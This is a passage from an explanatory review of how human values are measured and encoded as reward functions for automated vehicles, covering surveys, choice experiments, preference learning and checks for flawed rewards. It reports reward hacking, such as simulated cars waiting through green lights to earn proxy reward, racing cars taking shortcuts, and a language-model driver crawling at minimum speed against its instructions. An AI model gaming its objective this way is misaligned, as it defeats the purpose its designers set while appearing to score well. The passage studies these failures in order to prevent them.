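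The interviewers asked the experts to predict what everyone in the video would do next, but some also volunteered opinions about what the car should do. Several wanted it to overtake because they thought following slowly would disrupt traffic, frustrate people or make the cyclist uneasy. Only one, the sole legal expert, said it should stay behind. If the researchers had interviewed five lawyers, the balance of opinion might have been quite different.

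Interviews can uncover things a survey would miss. One expert cited safety as a reason to stay behind the cyclist and another cited it as a reason to overtake, so giving "safety" a higher weight would not settle the matter until somebody defined the term. Another expected the car to overtake because British law allows drivers to pass a cyclist travelling below 10 mph. That disagreement was partly about the law rather than values. Interviews like these do not produce weights, however. Suryana and colleagues conclude that safety always comes first and that a car may depart from the law only within narrow limits, but a programmer cannot work out from this how much risk to accept to avoid a minute's delay.

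Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026), in *Goodness behind a wheel*, surveyed a much larger group of experts. They wrote to nearly 4,000 scholars who had submitted work to a bioethics journal and analysed the answers of 457. The scholars judged everyday traffic scenes that differed in the driver's character, in whether the driver obeyed the rules and in whether a collision followed. A second study put similar scenes to lay people. In both studies, the driver's character had a strong and consistent effect on judgements, while rule-breaking and collisions affected them less reliably. The ethicists tended to agree with one another even though they favoured different moral theories.

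Cecchini and colleagues take this agreement as support for building shared ethical judgements into automated vehicles. The agreement is encouraging for everyday driving, but character matters to these judgements and is hard to capture in a reward function. A driver rushing an injured passenger to hospital and a drunk driver may speed in the same way, and a reward term for speed cannot distinguish them. The effects also changed depending on whether people read about a scene or watched it, so the results partly reflect how the scenes were presented.

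### Weights from a choice experiment

Reed and colleagues wanted legislatures to enact an "ethical goal function" for automated vehicles. In *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions*, Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate one from people's choices. They used discrete choice modelling, which infers how much people care about each feature of an option from the options they pick. People therefore don't have to assign weights to the features themselves, which most would find hard.

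The model works like the one for learning a reward from pedestrians' preferences, except that people can also choose neither option. An option's utility is the sum of the weights on its features. The higher its utility compared with the alternatives, the more likely people are to choose it.

Gros and colleagues recruited 89 people at a Dutch university and excluded two who failed attention checks. Each participant made 24 choices between two descriptions of what a car might do. The descriptions varied in six attributes, each with four levels. One attribute, "fair innings", is the idea that everyone has a claim to a certain span of life, so harming a young person is worse than harming an old one. In a pilot study, physical harm had dominated every other attribute. The researchers therefore split the options into two groups, one involving death or severe injury and the other involving minor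 injury or none, and never paired options from different groups. For such pairs, the goal function always takes the option in the less harmful group. It uses weights only within a group, so it combines a priority order with a weighted sum.

For choices involving death or severe injury, the weights were as follows.

| Attribute | Weights |
|---|---|
| Physical harm | Severe injury +0.45, death −0.70 |
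| Psychological harm | Moderate distress −0.99, severe trauma −1.54 |
| Responsibility of the person harmed | Full 0, partial −1.40, none −1.89, pushed or otherwise a victim of circumstances −1.47 |
| Age of the person harmed | Over 80 0, 50–70 −0.33, 20–49 −1.77, child −1.30 |
| Legality of the car's action | Legal 0, minor breach −1.71, moderate breach −1.24, severe breach −1.87 |
| Environmental harm | Minimal 0, low +0.49, moderate −0.41, high −0.60 |

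When one option harms a person who ran into the road without looking and an otherwise identical option harms someone on a crosswalk, their utilities differ by 1.89. The model predicts that 87% of people who choose one of the two would harm the person who ran into the road. For minor injuries, the difference is 0.49 and the prediction falls to 62%. Participants seem to have cared more about blame when the harm was severe.

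Some of the weights have strange consequences. Suppose a car can either kill someone while driving legally or severely injure someone after briefly entering a bus lane, which counts as a minor breach. If the options are otherwise the same, the first has a utility of −0.70 and the second has 0.45 − 1.71 = −1.26, so a car that maximises this function would kill the person. The participants are unlikely to have wanted this, since all of them said that physical harm should always count, while 21% said that legality never should. The standard errors on the legality weights are about 0.3 to 0.4, so the true order could well be the reverse. Many of the weights were also strongly correlated, which makes their effects hard to separate. Gros and colleagues removed or merged several of them, and the simplified model predicted 63.8% of choices correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

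The participants also disagreed with one another. Their Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.29. Researchers usually want at least 0.67 before drawing even tentative conclusions. Gros and colleagues reasonably reply that the disagreement reflects people's different values rather than measurement error. But it means that the function describes an average, and many individuals differ from it.

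The sample was also narrow. Only 8% of participants travelled mainly by private car, and nobody was over 54, although the function gives the least protection to people over 80. An earlier study, *A methodology for ethical decision-making in automated vehicles* (Gros, Werkhoven and colleagues, 2025), describes how a government or legislature could appoint people to represent society's values. The hundred people who filled this role in that study were aged 18 to 34, recruited on campus and paid €10 each.

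Larger surveys also have problems. *A Study of Common Principles for Decision-Making in Moral Dilemmas* reports that the Moral Machine collected 40 million decisions from 233 countries and regions, and cites Etienne's objection that these do not represent society's general view. Because people chose to visit the website, even this many answers may not be representative. The options offered can also affect the results. The Moral Machine did not let people choose for the car to stay in its lane and make an emergency stop. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* reviews another survey in which participants preferred that option, whether or not it produced the best outcome.

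### Training a car on ratings

Researchers can also use people's judgements to train a policy directly. Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *The Ethical Decision Head*, built a program that takes over when braking can no longer prevent a collision. It can hold its course, swerve left or swerve right. Raters compared pairs of manoeuvres and said which was more ethical, and a reward model learned to score actions from these comparisons. The total reward was

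$$R = 0.3\,R_{\text{base}} + 0.7\,R_{\text{learned}}$$

Mbrice and colleagues describe the base reward as encoding hard safety constraints, but it works as a penalty because it is added to the learned score. The base reward has a weight of 0.3 and the learned score a weight of 0.7. The learned score can range from −3 to 3, so the ratings can favour one action over another by as much as 0.7 × 6 = 4.2. A base penalty outweighs that maximum only if it is larger than 14, since 0.3 × 14 = 4.2. By choosing the weights, the designers decided how much the raters' judgement would count.

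Mbrice and colleagues trained the program on 160 scenarios and tested it on 40 others, comparing its choices with the action that would hit the fewest pedestrians. The program chose that action in 42.5% of the tests when trained with human ratings, compared with a peak of 90.3% when trained directly on the base reward. The researchers explain that the raters rewarded self-sacrifice over minimising casualties and that the program learned this preference, which they interpret as learning ethics as people practise it.

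The evidence for this reading is weak, mainly because there were only two raters. The program trained on their ratings also never swerved left, although swerving left would have caused the fewest casualties in half of the 200 scenarios. Admiration for self-sacrifice does not obviously explain why the program would avoid swerving left but not right. A simpler explanation is that the reward model fitted quirks in a small set of ratings, and a caption in the paper mentions overfitting to "human preference noise".

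The experiment also cannot show whether the ratings made the car's choices worse, because its accuracy score rests on the assumption that hitting the fewest pedestrians is right. If the raters had good reasons to reject that rule, a low score would not mean that the car chose badly. Whether they had such reasons is an ethical question that a larger experiment would not settle.

### Inferring values from behaviour

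Inferring values from observed behaviour avoids the artificial questions of a survey, but many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. If a driver always chooses route A over routes B and C, the choices do not show whether the driver prefers B or C. The weight on a value also depends on what the value means. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) therefore learn meanings and weights separately in *Learning the value systems of agents with preference-based and inverse reinforcement learning*. Their method first learns what each value means from experts, who judge how much better one option is than another on that value alone. It then infers from a person's choices how much weight the person gives each value.

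They give the example of two routes scored for efficiency and sustainability. Both scores are costs, so they are negative.

| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability | Total if efficiency counts double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the city | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 |
| By highway | −2.1 | −1.2 | −5.4 |

A traveller who considers efficiency twice as important as sustainability still takes the slower highway, because it saves so much fuel. The highway scores 0.8 higher on sustainability and the city route scores 0.3 higher on efficiency, so the traveller chooses the city route only if efficiency counts more than 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7, times as much as sustainability. If sustainability also included something that narrowed its gap from 0.8 to 0.2, that threshold would fall to about 0.67. Someone who drives through the city therefore appears to care far more about efficiency than about sustainability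 under the first definition, but might care less about it under the second.

The method worked almost perfectly in simulation. On part of Shanghai's road network, the learned meanings ranked every pair of test routes correctly. In a test with simulated firefighters, the program recovered weights of 0.2 and 0.8 as 0.201 and 0.800. But the simulated travellers and firefighters were programmed to follow weighted sums of the kind the method is designed to recover. Real people are inconsistent, and they choose routes for reasons that nobody has listed.

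Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues also assume that everyone understands a value in roughly the same way. They acknowledge that this assumption can fail, since fairness may mean balanced give and take to one person and an equal share of the work to another. When drivers disagree in this way about a merge, their differences go beyond how much weight they give each value, and a program that assumes a single meaning will misinterpret at least one of them.

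Observed driving is also biased because it records only the person at the wheel. For example, Sun and colleagues learned a weight on courtesy from lane changes that contain no direct evidence of how much courtesy the other drivers thought they deserved.

### Cars that people approve of but would not buy

Even if people's values could be measured perfectly, the result would depend on the role in which they answer. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016) reports six online surveys, conducted in 2015 with 182 to 451 American participants each. In the first survey, 76% thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Approval fell to 23% when the sacrifice would save only one pedestrian.

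The answers changed when the surveys asked participants to rate, on a scale up to 100, how likely they were to buy each type of car.

| Type of car | Median likelihood of buying |
|---|---|
| Protects its passengers at all costs | 50 |
| Minimises casualties, even if the buyer and a relative die | 19 |
| Not subject to a rule that requires it to minimise casualties | 59 |
| Subject to such a rule | 21 |

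The first two rows come from one survey and the last two from another. Average agreement with enforcing a sacrifice by law was only about 40 out of 100, even when the sacrifice would save ten lives.

These purchases were hypothetical and hardly anyone had used an automated car at the time, and Bonnefon and colleagues warn that attitudes may change. Their scenarios also made death certain. *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles* measured how high the risk to pedestrians had to be before participants would put the driver at risk to protect them. This threshold rose by less than one percentage point for each point of risk to the driver. With five pedestrians, as in the study's first experiment, a rule that minimised expected injuries would raise the threshold by only 2 percentage points for every 10 points of risk to the driver, so any steeper rise favours the driver.

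*Ethical dilemmas are really important to potential adopters of autonomous vehicles* predicts that people will be more self-serving about their own car than about automated vehicles in general. A manufacturer that surveys its customers and a government that surveys its citizens could therefore get opposite answers from the same people. Both answers can be sincere, because someone can believe that all cars should minimise casualties and still not want to be among the few who own one that does.

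### From preference to norm

Many proposals to program cars from survey data rely on an argument like this:

1. People prefer that the vehicle do X.
2. The vehicle should do what people prefer.
3. So the vehicle should do X.

People may prefer X as citizens but reject it as buyers, which already casts doubt on the first premise. Even if the measurements were good and everyone answered in the same role, no survey of preferences could establish the second premise, because it is a moral claim.

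Prejudice is the clearest counterexample. The Moral Machine described some characters as homeless and others as executives. Even if most people would rather save the executive, a car should not steer towards the homeless person. Age is less clear-cut, since the idea of fair innings at least offers a reason to favour younger people. Yet many of the Dutch participants found choosing by age ethically problematic even though age affected their choices, and Gros and colleagues note that Germany prohibits it. Designers can leave such attributes out, but they are then judging preferences by another standard, such as people's equal standing, so the second premise needs qualifying.

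Preferences can also rest on false beliefs. Suppose parents want cars to pass a school at 40 km/h instead of 30 because they think it will save them a minute. On a 300-metre street it saves 9 seconds. If they would accept the extra risk to save a minute but not to save 9 seconds, a car that drives at 40 makes a trade they would reject. One remedy is to ask people about trade-offs, as a choice experiment does, and let the car calculate the speed. This works only if people understand the trade-offs, and few have an intuitive sense of a risk of three in a million.

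How much a minority's preferences count depends on how the designers combine the survey answers. In the earlier cost function for approaching a crosswalk, suppose 80 of 100 residents would give pedestrian risk a weight of 1, and the other 20, who mostly walk, would give it a weight of 4. A majority vote sets the weight at 1, and the car approaches at 7.4 m/s. Averaging the answers gives a weight of 1.6 and a speed of 6.3 m/s. If the 20 who mostly walk decide, the weight is 4 and the speed is 4.6 m/s. Each method respects some residents' preferences, and the survey cannot determine which method is fair.

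Values also differ between countries, and a car can cross a border mid-drive. Gros and colleagues suggest repeating their experiment in each country and using local weights. Local weights suit matters of custom, such as who usually yields at a crossing, because a car that ignores local practice will confuse people, but they are a poor way to decide whose life gets protection. One of Suryana and colleagues' experts similarly wanted cars to uphold legal standards even where unsafe local habits prevail.

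### Deliberation and democratic procedure

A defender of the argument can reply that these cases count against raw preferences, and that a car should follow the preferences people would have after learning the facts and hearing from those affected. A citizens' assembly tries to approximate those preferences. Organisers choose members by lot to resemble the population, and the members question experts and discuss the issue before making recommendations. In the school example, they would learn about the 9 seconds and perhaps hear from a child who walks along the street. Deliberation helps most with misinformation. It may also weaken prejudice, because members have to give reasons to the people who would bear the consequences. But a small minority may still have only one or two members in the assembly, and nobody has elected the assembly to decide for everyone else.

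Democratic procedure replaces the second premise with the claim that the vehicle should follow rules adopted through a legitimate public process, within limits that protect everyone's basic rights. Such a rule has authority because citizens could take part in choosing the legislature, can challenge the rule in public and can vote for people who will repeal it, whether or not the rule matches the average preference. The limits are essential because a parliament can be as prejudiced as a survey sample. Children and foreign visitors rely on them entirely because they cannot vote.

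On this view, the people who decide use surveys as evidence. Gros and colleagues propose a cycle in which public preferences inform the design of a car's rules, government keeps the rules within legal and moral bounds, and experience on the road leads to revisions. This is a sensible role for an ethical goal function, as long as the government does not treat the estimated weights as if people had voted for them.

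Bonnefon and colleagues point out that a rule requiring cars to minimise casualties could put buyers off and delay a safer technology, and even a legitimate parliament has to consider this danger. Suppose automated cars would prevent 1,000 deaths a year, and the rule would prevent another 20. A one-year delay would then mean 1,000 more deaths, which the rule would take 50 years to make up. Parliament therefore has a reason to look for a rule that buyers will accept, or to phase the rule in, but this does not give buyers the authority to decide how much risk pedestrians face.

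Legislatures move slowly and seldom write numerical weights into statutes, so developers will continue to choose many of the numbers. But a law can settle a conflict without containing a complete reward function. For the car behind the cyclist, a legislature could set the speed below which a driver may cross the line to overtake. One of Suryana and colleagues' experts said British law sets it at 10 mph.

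## Testing a reward function against the values behind it

Developers who have settled on values and weights can still write a reward function that ranks drives in an order they did not intend. Watching the trained car is an unreliable test, because bad driving may come from the reward function or from a learning algorithm that has not yet maximised it. Knox and colleagues therefore developed eight checks, most of which need only the reward formula and some arithmetic. They applied the checks to 19 publications on reinforcement learning for automated driving and examined ten in detail, usually after writing to the researchers. The publications date from 2017 to 2020, so the findings below describe that period.

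| Check | What it looks for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe reward shaping | Rewards for a way of driving instead of its outcome | 13 of 19 publications had shaped rewards |
| 2. Preference comparison | A higher return for a drive that everyone thinks worse | 7 of 9 reward functions |
| 3. Indifference points | More tolerance of risk than people have | All 9 |
| 4. Learnable loopholes | Bad behaviour that earns reward | No blatant cases |
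| 5. Missing attributes | Outcomes that matter but do not affect the return | All 10 |
| 6. Redundant attributes | Two terms that count the same outcome | No count |
| 7. Trial-and-error design | Adjusting the reward until the trained car drives well | All 8 teams that described their process |
| 8. Incomplete description | No statement of the full reward, the discounting, the time step or what ends a drive | 9 of 10 |

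In the 2023 journal version, the first five checks identify flaws and the last three give warnings. A missing attribute was only a warning in the 2021 preprint.

### Comparing two drives

The second check takes two drives that everyone would rank the same way and compares their returns. Knox and colleagues chose a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash a higher return. (In the tenth, collisions were impossible.)

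One of the seven reward functions came from the paper that introduced the CARLA simulator. It gives 1 point for each metre of progress. On a 1-kilometre route, a crash halfway returns about 501: 500 for distance plus 3 for gaining speed, minus about 2 for the crash. Staying parked returns 0, so a policy that crashes halfway through every trip scores better than one that never sets out. Designers can easily miss this flaw because a completed drive scores highest (1,003), and the flaw matters only when success is uncertain.

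The same comparison can reveal a problem in a term that looks harmless. Suppose a reward function measures progress as the share of the route completed. One taxi always stops halfway through the route, while another completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they begin. Both average 50% progress, but Knox and colleagues would rather use the second for their own commutes.

### Indifference points

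The third check asks how much risk a reward function accepts. It needs a third drive, one that reaches the destination. If G is the return, there is some probability p of success at which setting off is exactly as good as staying parked:

$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

One of the two reward functions that passed the second check was for crossing an intersection. It subtracts 0.01 for every fifth of a second and 10 for a collision, and adds 1 for getting across. Knox and colleagues assumed that a successful crossing takes 4 seconds and that a car that never moves runs out of time after 20. The returns are then 0.8 for success, −10.1 for a crash halfway and −1 for staying put, so

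$$p = \frac{-1 - (-10.1)}{0.8 - (-10.1)} \approx 0.835$$

A car that crashes on one attempt in six is therefore about as good, by this measure, as one that does not move. To compare this with human driving, Knox and colleagues convert p into a distance:

$$\text{km per collision} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p} + 0.5\right) \times L$$

Here p/(1 − p) is the number of successful drives per crash, 0.5 is the half drive that ends in the crash, and L is the length of the route. With a route of 0.02 km, the result is one collision every 0.11 km.

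The other reward function that passed the second check was the strictest of the nine, at 1.02 km per collision. Knox and colleagues estimate that drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 travel about 2,000 times as far between collisions. The comparison is rough, partly because the human figures count only collisions recorded by police, but even a large error would leave a wide gap.

The time limit also affects the result. In the version of the intersection task with a blocked view, the limit was 60 seconds, so the return for staying put falls to −3. If the other returns stay the same, the distance falls to 47 metres. The longer limit makes the reward function more tolerant of collisions at intersections where the car sees less.

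The intersection reward would need a collision penalty of about 180,000, instead of 10, to require 2,000 km between collisions. One objection is that a learning program that drives badly at first would then learn that the safest policy is not to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or raising the penalty in stages to its full value during training.

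A reward that only penalizes collisions can teach a car to stand still. *DriveMind* (2025) describes an earlier reward of this kind, and the cars trained on it ended up at almost zero speed. This reward passes the second check because a crash scores below staying parked. But a parked car and one that drives without crashing both score 0, so setting off is never worth any risk. The indifference point should instead match the risk people accept, which is more than zero.

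### Rewards for a way of driving

Reward shaping means adding rewards that guide a learning program towards good behaviour, usually because rewards for outcomes come too rarely for it to learn from. Common examples are rewards for staying near the centre of the lane, steering straight or keeping away from other vehicles. Knox and colleagues advise designers to "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them", because it is easy to think of situations in which these behaviours are wrong. For instance, a penalty for changing lanes discourages the car from moving away from an erratic driver.

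Some kinds of shaping are safe, in the sense that they leave the best policies unchanged. The best-known method, which Ng, Harada and Russell published in 1999, gives every state s a potential Φ(s) and adds to the reward only the change in potential:

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here s′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor. The program multiplies a reward by γ once for each step the reward lies in the future. Suppose γ is 1 and the potential falls by 1 for each metre the car is from the centre of its lane. A car that moves out by 1 metre to give a cyclist room loses 1 point and regains it when it returns. An ordinary penalty of 1 point per metre for every second would take 4 points from the same car if it stayed out for 4 seconds, which encourages it to squeeze past the cyclist.

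Knox and colleagues examined eight of the shaped reward functions in detail. None of the papers separated the shaping from the true reward or guaranteed that the shaping was safe.

The distinction between outcomes and ways of driving is less clear for some values than for others. Knox and colleagues class a penalty for overlapping the oncoming lane as shaping. That is right if lane rules matter only because they prevent crashes, but if respect for traffic law matters in itself, staying in lane is part of what the designer wants to achieve. Knox and colleagues allow for this in one case, a reward for keeping right, which some American states require by law. The same question applies to courtesy, because people care how a car treats them even when it has no further consequences. Before running this check, a designer therefore has to decide which values the car should respect for their own sake.

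### Missing and redundant attributes

A reward function neither rewards nor penalizes an outcome that has no effect on the return. Knox and colleagues' provisional list of what driving affects includes progress, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and effects on the world outside. All ten reward functions they examined in detail lacked at least one of these. Most had some version of time, collisions and progress. None had a term for the delay the car causes other drivers, or for how it distributes risk among the people around it.

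A designer can look for such gaps by changing one thing at a time. For example, the designer could compare two drives that are identical except that in one of them the car holds up a line of cyclists for a minute. If the returns are equal, the reward function doesn't account for the cyclists' time.

Adding a term to fill a gap can make the reward function count the same outcome twice. Knox and colleagues give the example of a penalty for collisions and a penalty for repair costs that both include damage to the car. They suggest separating harm to people, harm to objects and repair costs, so that each counts once.

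### When a proxy becomes the target

Many of these terms are proxies, so they are subject to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. In ordinary driving, behaviour that scores well on a proxy usually serves the value behind it. But a learning program searches millions of possible behaviours for the highest score, and it may find one that scores well without serving the value.

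The first example concerns respect for traffic law. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) retrained Roach, a well-known driving program for CARLA. Its reward includes a term for matching a desired speed, and the desired speed at a red light is zero, which seems a sensible proxy for obeying the signal. But the lights in CARLA are red for much longer than they are green, and some of the cars learned to wait through the green light to collect the reward for standing at the next red one. In most training runs the cars eventually stopped doing this, but once fully trained they still approached green lights unusually slowly.

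The second example concerns fairness to competitors in a racing game. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) needed to measure sportsmanship. Earlier work had used the time a car spends in contact with others. But some of their cars gained an unfair advantage by taking illegal shortcuts, which a car can do without touching another, so they also measured the time spent off the track. Similarly, a car on a road could pass a queue on the shoulder and push in at the front without touching any other car.

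Trading one real goal against another is different from exploiting a proxy. As Knox and colleagues explain, a car may burn more fuel to avoid a crash, and the overall result is better. But a car that raises its score by waiting at a green light is exploiting a proxy, because nobody is better off. A reward for being trusted can be exploited in the same way if the car can earn it by sending reassuring messages.

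### Checking the crosswalk rewards

The checks also apply to the rewards in Thornton's preliminary crosswalk controller: +100 for finishing the path, −50 for any action other than stopping while a pedestrian is crossing, and −5 for exceeding 6 m/s when the view is blocked. The calculations that follow, which are not Thornton's, assume no discounting and a car that stays below 6 m/s. Like the model, they also assume that a pedestrian on the crosswalk stands still, so a car that waits for the pedestrian never reaches the end of the path.

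| When the car pays the penalty of 50 | Return for driving through | Return for waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Once | 50 | 0 |
| At two steps | 0 | 0 |
| At three steps | −50 | 0 |

If the penalty applies only once, the reward function fails the preference comparison, because driving through without yielding scores higher than waiting. If it applies at three or more steps, waiting scores higher. The wording suggests a penalty at every step, but then the result depends on the length of a step. If driving through takes 2 seconds, half-second steps lead to four penalties, and waiting scores 100 points higher. With 2-second steps there is one penalty, and driving through scores 50 points higher. Thornton's paper gives neither the step length nor the discount factor, so the eighth check determines whether the pedestrian's safety counts for more than finishing the trip.

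Real pedestrians eventually move on, so without discounting, a car that waits for them still earns the full 100 points, however long it takes. Yielding then beats driving through, even if the penalty for driving through is applied only once. Discounting can reverse this. If each step reduces later rewards by 1%, the 100 points are worth less than 50 after 69 steps. At ten steps per second, that is about 7 seconds, and some people need longer to cross a road.

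The risk tolerance is also high. With three charges, the returns are 100 for a drive that meets nobody, 0 for staying put and −50 for failing to yield, so p is one third. Setting off scores the same as staying put when the car fails to yield on two drives out of three. A car that sees the pedestrian in time can stop, so this matters mainly when the truck hides the crosswalk. Lowering the tolerance to one failure in a thousand drives would require a total penalty of 100,000 for each failure.

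The penalty of 5 for speed looks like shaping, since driving at 7 m/s past an empty crosswalk harms nobody. It also overlaps with the penalty for failing to yield, because the controller already considers the chance that someone is there. One could defend it by arguing that exposing people to risk is wrong even when nobody is hurt, but then the penalty should rise with the risk. The reward function also omits attributes such as the severity of a collision and the delay to drivers behind.

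This doesn't mean the controller would have run anyone over. The car in the simulations was too cautious, for reasons outside the reward function. But a designer could have found the dependence on timing in a few minutes, before running any simulation.

### Has practice improved?

Recent surveys suggest that reward design has improved only a little. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) repeats the advice to measure outcomes, but finds that shaping still works in practice and calls reward design an open problem. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) criticises researchers for still relying on sparse or poorly shaped rewards and for testing only a few hand-made variants. New papers still use the familiar terms. For example, the reward in *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous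 Driving* (2026) includes a bonus for speed and a penalty for distance from the lane centre.

At least some papers report their reward functions better. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) lists every coefficient of two reward functions and trains the same network on each. The simple one rewards reaching the goal without colliding or leaving the road, and the complex one includes shaping terms.

Jaeger and colleagues, who cite Knox and colleagues, went further and removed most of the shaping. Their reward at each step is

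$$r_t = RC_t \times \prod p_t - T$$

RC_t is the percentage of the route the car completes in that step. Each p_t is a factor between 0 and 1 that reduces the reward when the car commits a lesser violation, such as speeding. A collision or a red-light violation ends the drive and subtracts T, which is 1. The whole route is worth 100 points, so a car cannot collect endless reward by waiting at lights.

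On a CARLA benchmark, this reward scored 38 and Roach's scored 34 when each had its better training settings and a similar amount of data. With thirty times as much data, the simple reward's score rose to 64. It still fails the preference comparison. If no other penalty applies, a crash halfway along the route returns 50 − 1 = 49, while staying parked returns at most 0. Running a red light at the same point also returns 49, so the reward does not distinguish it from hitting a pedestrian. Jaeger and colleagues kept T small so that the program would not learn early in training to avoid driving. Knox and colleagues had tried to address the same problem with a penalty that grows. A priority order with collisions at the top would correctly rank staying parked above crashing, but it can also leave a car standing still.

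Other researchers have used language models to write reward functions. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) gives the usual reason, that writing and tuning rewards by hand is laborious and error-prone. Ma and colleagues asked a language model to write reward functions for winning races with good sportsmanship. In each of four rounds it wrote ten, the system trained cars on five, and a second model that can interpret video picked the best car. When a person commented on that car after each round, all ten runs of the experiment produced a car that met the limits on contact and on leaving the track, compared with only three of ten when a language model supplied the comments.

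Their system included an automated preference comparison to choose which five reward functions to train. It scored each one by how often it agreed with earlier judgements about pairs of drives:

$$\sigma = \frac{\text{agreements} - \text{disagreements}}{\text{number of pairs}}$$

A reward function that agrees on 80 pairs out of 100 scores 0.6. The score did not predict which cars would do well until it was based on about 100 judgements, and each run collected at most 40. A single clear case, such as the crash and the parked car, can be enough to rule out a bad reward function, but choosing among plausible ones takes many more cases.

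Language models can also score the driving directly. In *Are LLMs The Way Forward?* (2025), Anvar, Chen and colleagues used two small models to score a car's actions during training. This reduced collisions in several settings but made the cars slower. When the models drove by themselves, one avoided collisions in 94% of highway drives. It did so by travelling close to the simulator's minimum speed, despite instructions to keep to about 30 m/s when safe, which a test that counted only collisions would not have shown.

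Automation does not get rid of trial and error either. In *Orchestrate, Generate, Reflect* (2025), models write the reward code and the system judges it by how often the trained car completes its task. This is a faster version of the process that all eight teams described to Knox and colleagues, and it carries the same risk that the reward suits only the test scenes. *DriveReward* (2026) replaces the formula with a trained model that scores driving, and it raised one program's benchmark score from 40.2 to 51.4. Nobody can read such a model's weights the way they can read a formula, but the preference and risk checks need only the returns, so a developer could still give the model a crash and a parked car to score.

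### When people disagree about the right answer

The checks work well on the crash and the parked car because nearly everyone agrees on the answer. People disagree about whether a car behind a slow cyclist on a road with a double yellow line should overtake. If 55 in 100 want it to stay behind and 45 want it to overtake, the reward function contradicts a large group whichever drive gets the higher return, and the check cannot establish which group is right. Even in the racing game, where the rules are clear, experienced players who compared pairs of cars agreed with one another only 78.5% of the time.

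Indifference points can test a reward function only if there is an agreed level of acceptable risk. Knox and colleagues inferred a very rough range for collisions from American law, which lets 16-year-olds drive but forbids driving drunk. There is no similar range for how much delay justifies crossing a line, or how much risk to a cyclist is acceptable to save a passenger time. The distance between collisions also doesn't show who gets hurt, so it cannot detect a reward function that puts most of the harm on cyclists.

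When groups disagree about values, a developer can still use the checks by running them separately for each group. If a reward function matches passengers' judgements in 90% of comparisons and cyclists' in 50%, the developer knows that it reflects passengers' judgements better than cyclists'.

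## Can every value be written as a reward?

Checking a reward function for flaws makes sense only if a correct one exists. Reinforcement learning researchers call the general form of this assumption the reward hypothesis, which Richard Sutton, one of the field's founders, put forward in 2004. It holds that any goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number received over time. If this is true, a value such as reciprocity may be hard to write down, but some reward function captures it. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) credits the hypothesis with inspiring much of the field's best work, but points out that accepting it means leaving out goals that involve incomparable values.

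### Five conditions

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) shows which goals satisfy the hypothesis. It treats a goal as a set of preferences between histories (everything the vehicle observes and does) and between gambles over histories. A reward that depends only on the latest step can express these preferences if and only if they meet five conditions.

| Condition | What it requires |
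|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two options, one is better or they are equally good |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C |
| Independence | Mixing two options with the same chance of the same third outcome never changes which is better |
| Continuity | If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B |
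| Temporal indifference | A step shrinks the differences between all possible continuations by the same factor, and never reverses them |

Completeness requires that any two outcomes can be ranked or judged equally good. It fails for incommensurable values, such as a child's privacy and safety in the family car with the camera. Bowling and colleagues mention a driverless taxi that has to balance safety, punctuality and energy use. A reward function for that taxi has to rank every combination of the three.

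Transitivity is a reasonable assumption for most values in driving. A priority order with tolerances can violate it by producing circular preferences, but most people would call that a fault in the formula, since nobody intended those preferences.

Independence conflicts with a common idea of fairness. Suppose the car can let in only one of two drivers, one waiting in a side street on the left and the other on the right, and their claims are equal, so either choice is equally good. Independence then implies that tossing a coin is no better than always favouring the left, although many people would think the coin fairer because it gives both drivers a chance. A designer can treat "let in after a fair toss" and "let in by default" as different outcomes and score them differently, but the car then has to record how it made the choice.

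Limits on an average also violate independence, as Bowling and colleagues show with an abstract example. In a driving example with invented numbers, the average risk to others must not exceed 4. Passing a cyclist carefully earns 5 points for progress at a risk of 4, while squeezing past earns 8 at a risk of 6. The careful pass is better because squeezing past exceeds the limit. If half of all drives instead take place on an empty road, with 10 points for progress and no risk, the careful policy averages 7.5 points at a risk of 2, and the squeezing policy averages 9 points at a risk of 3. Both are within the limit, so squeezing past is now better, although the cyclist faces the same danger as before. In this case the limit on the average seems to be wrong, rather than independence.

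Continuity rules out absolute prohibitions. If arriving a minute early is better than arriving on time, continuity requires that some nonzero probability of killing someone be small enough to accept for the chance of arriving early. Driving at all means accepting such a probability, so continuity fits road safety better than absolute prohibitions do. But it does not fit a ban on steering towards people because of their race, which no saving of time could justify at any probability. A strict priority order can express that ban because it violates continuity.

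When preferences meet the first four conditions, a classic theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern guarantees a utility u for every whole history. The reward for a step can then be the change in utility that the step brings:

$$r_t = u(h_t) - u(h_{t-1})$$

where h_t is the history up to and including step t. Added up over a drive, these rewards give the utility of the whole drive, so the hypothesis holds almost trivially. But this reward may depend on everything that has happened since the car set off. The fifth condition removes that dependence, because it lets the utility of a drive split into two parts:

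$$u(\text{step, then the rest}) = r(\text{step}) + \gamma(\text{step}) \times u(\text{the rest})$$

The factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The best way to continue does not depend on the step already taken, which is seldom true for a value about how people have treated one another.

### Taking turns at a merge

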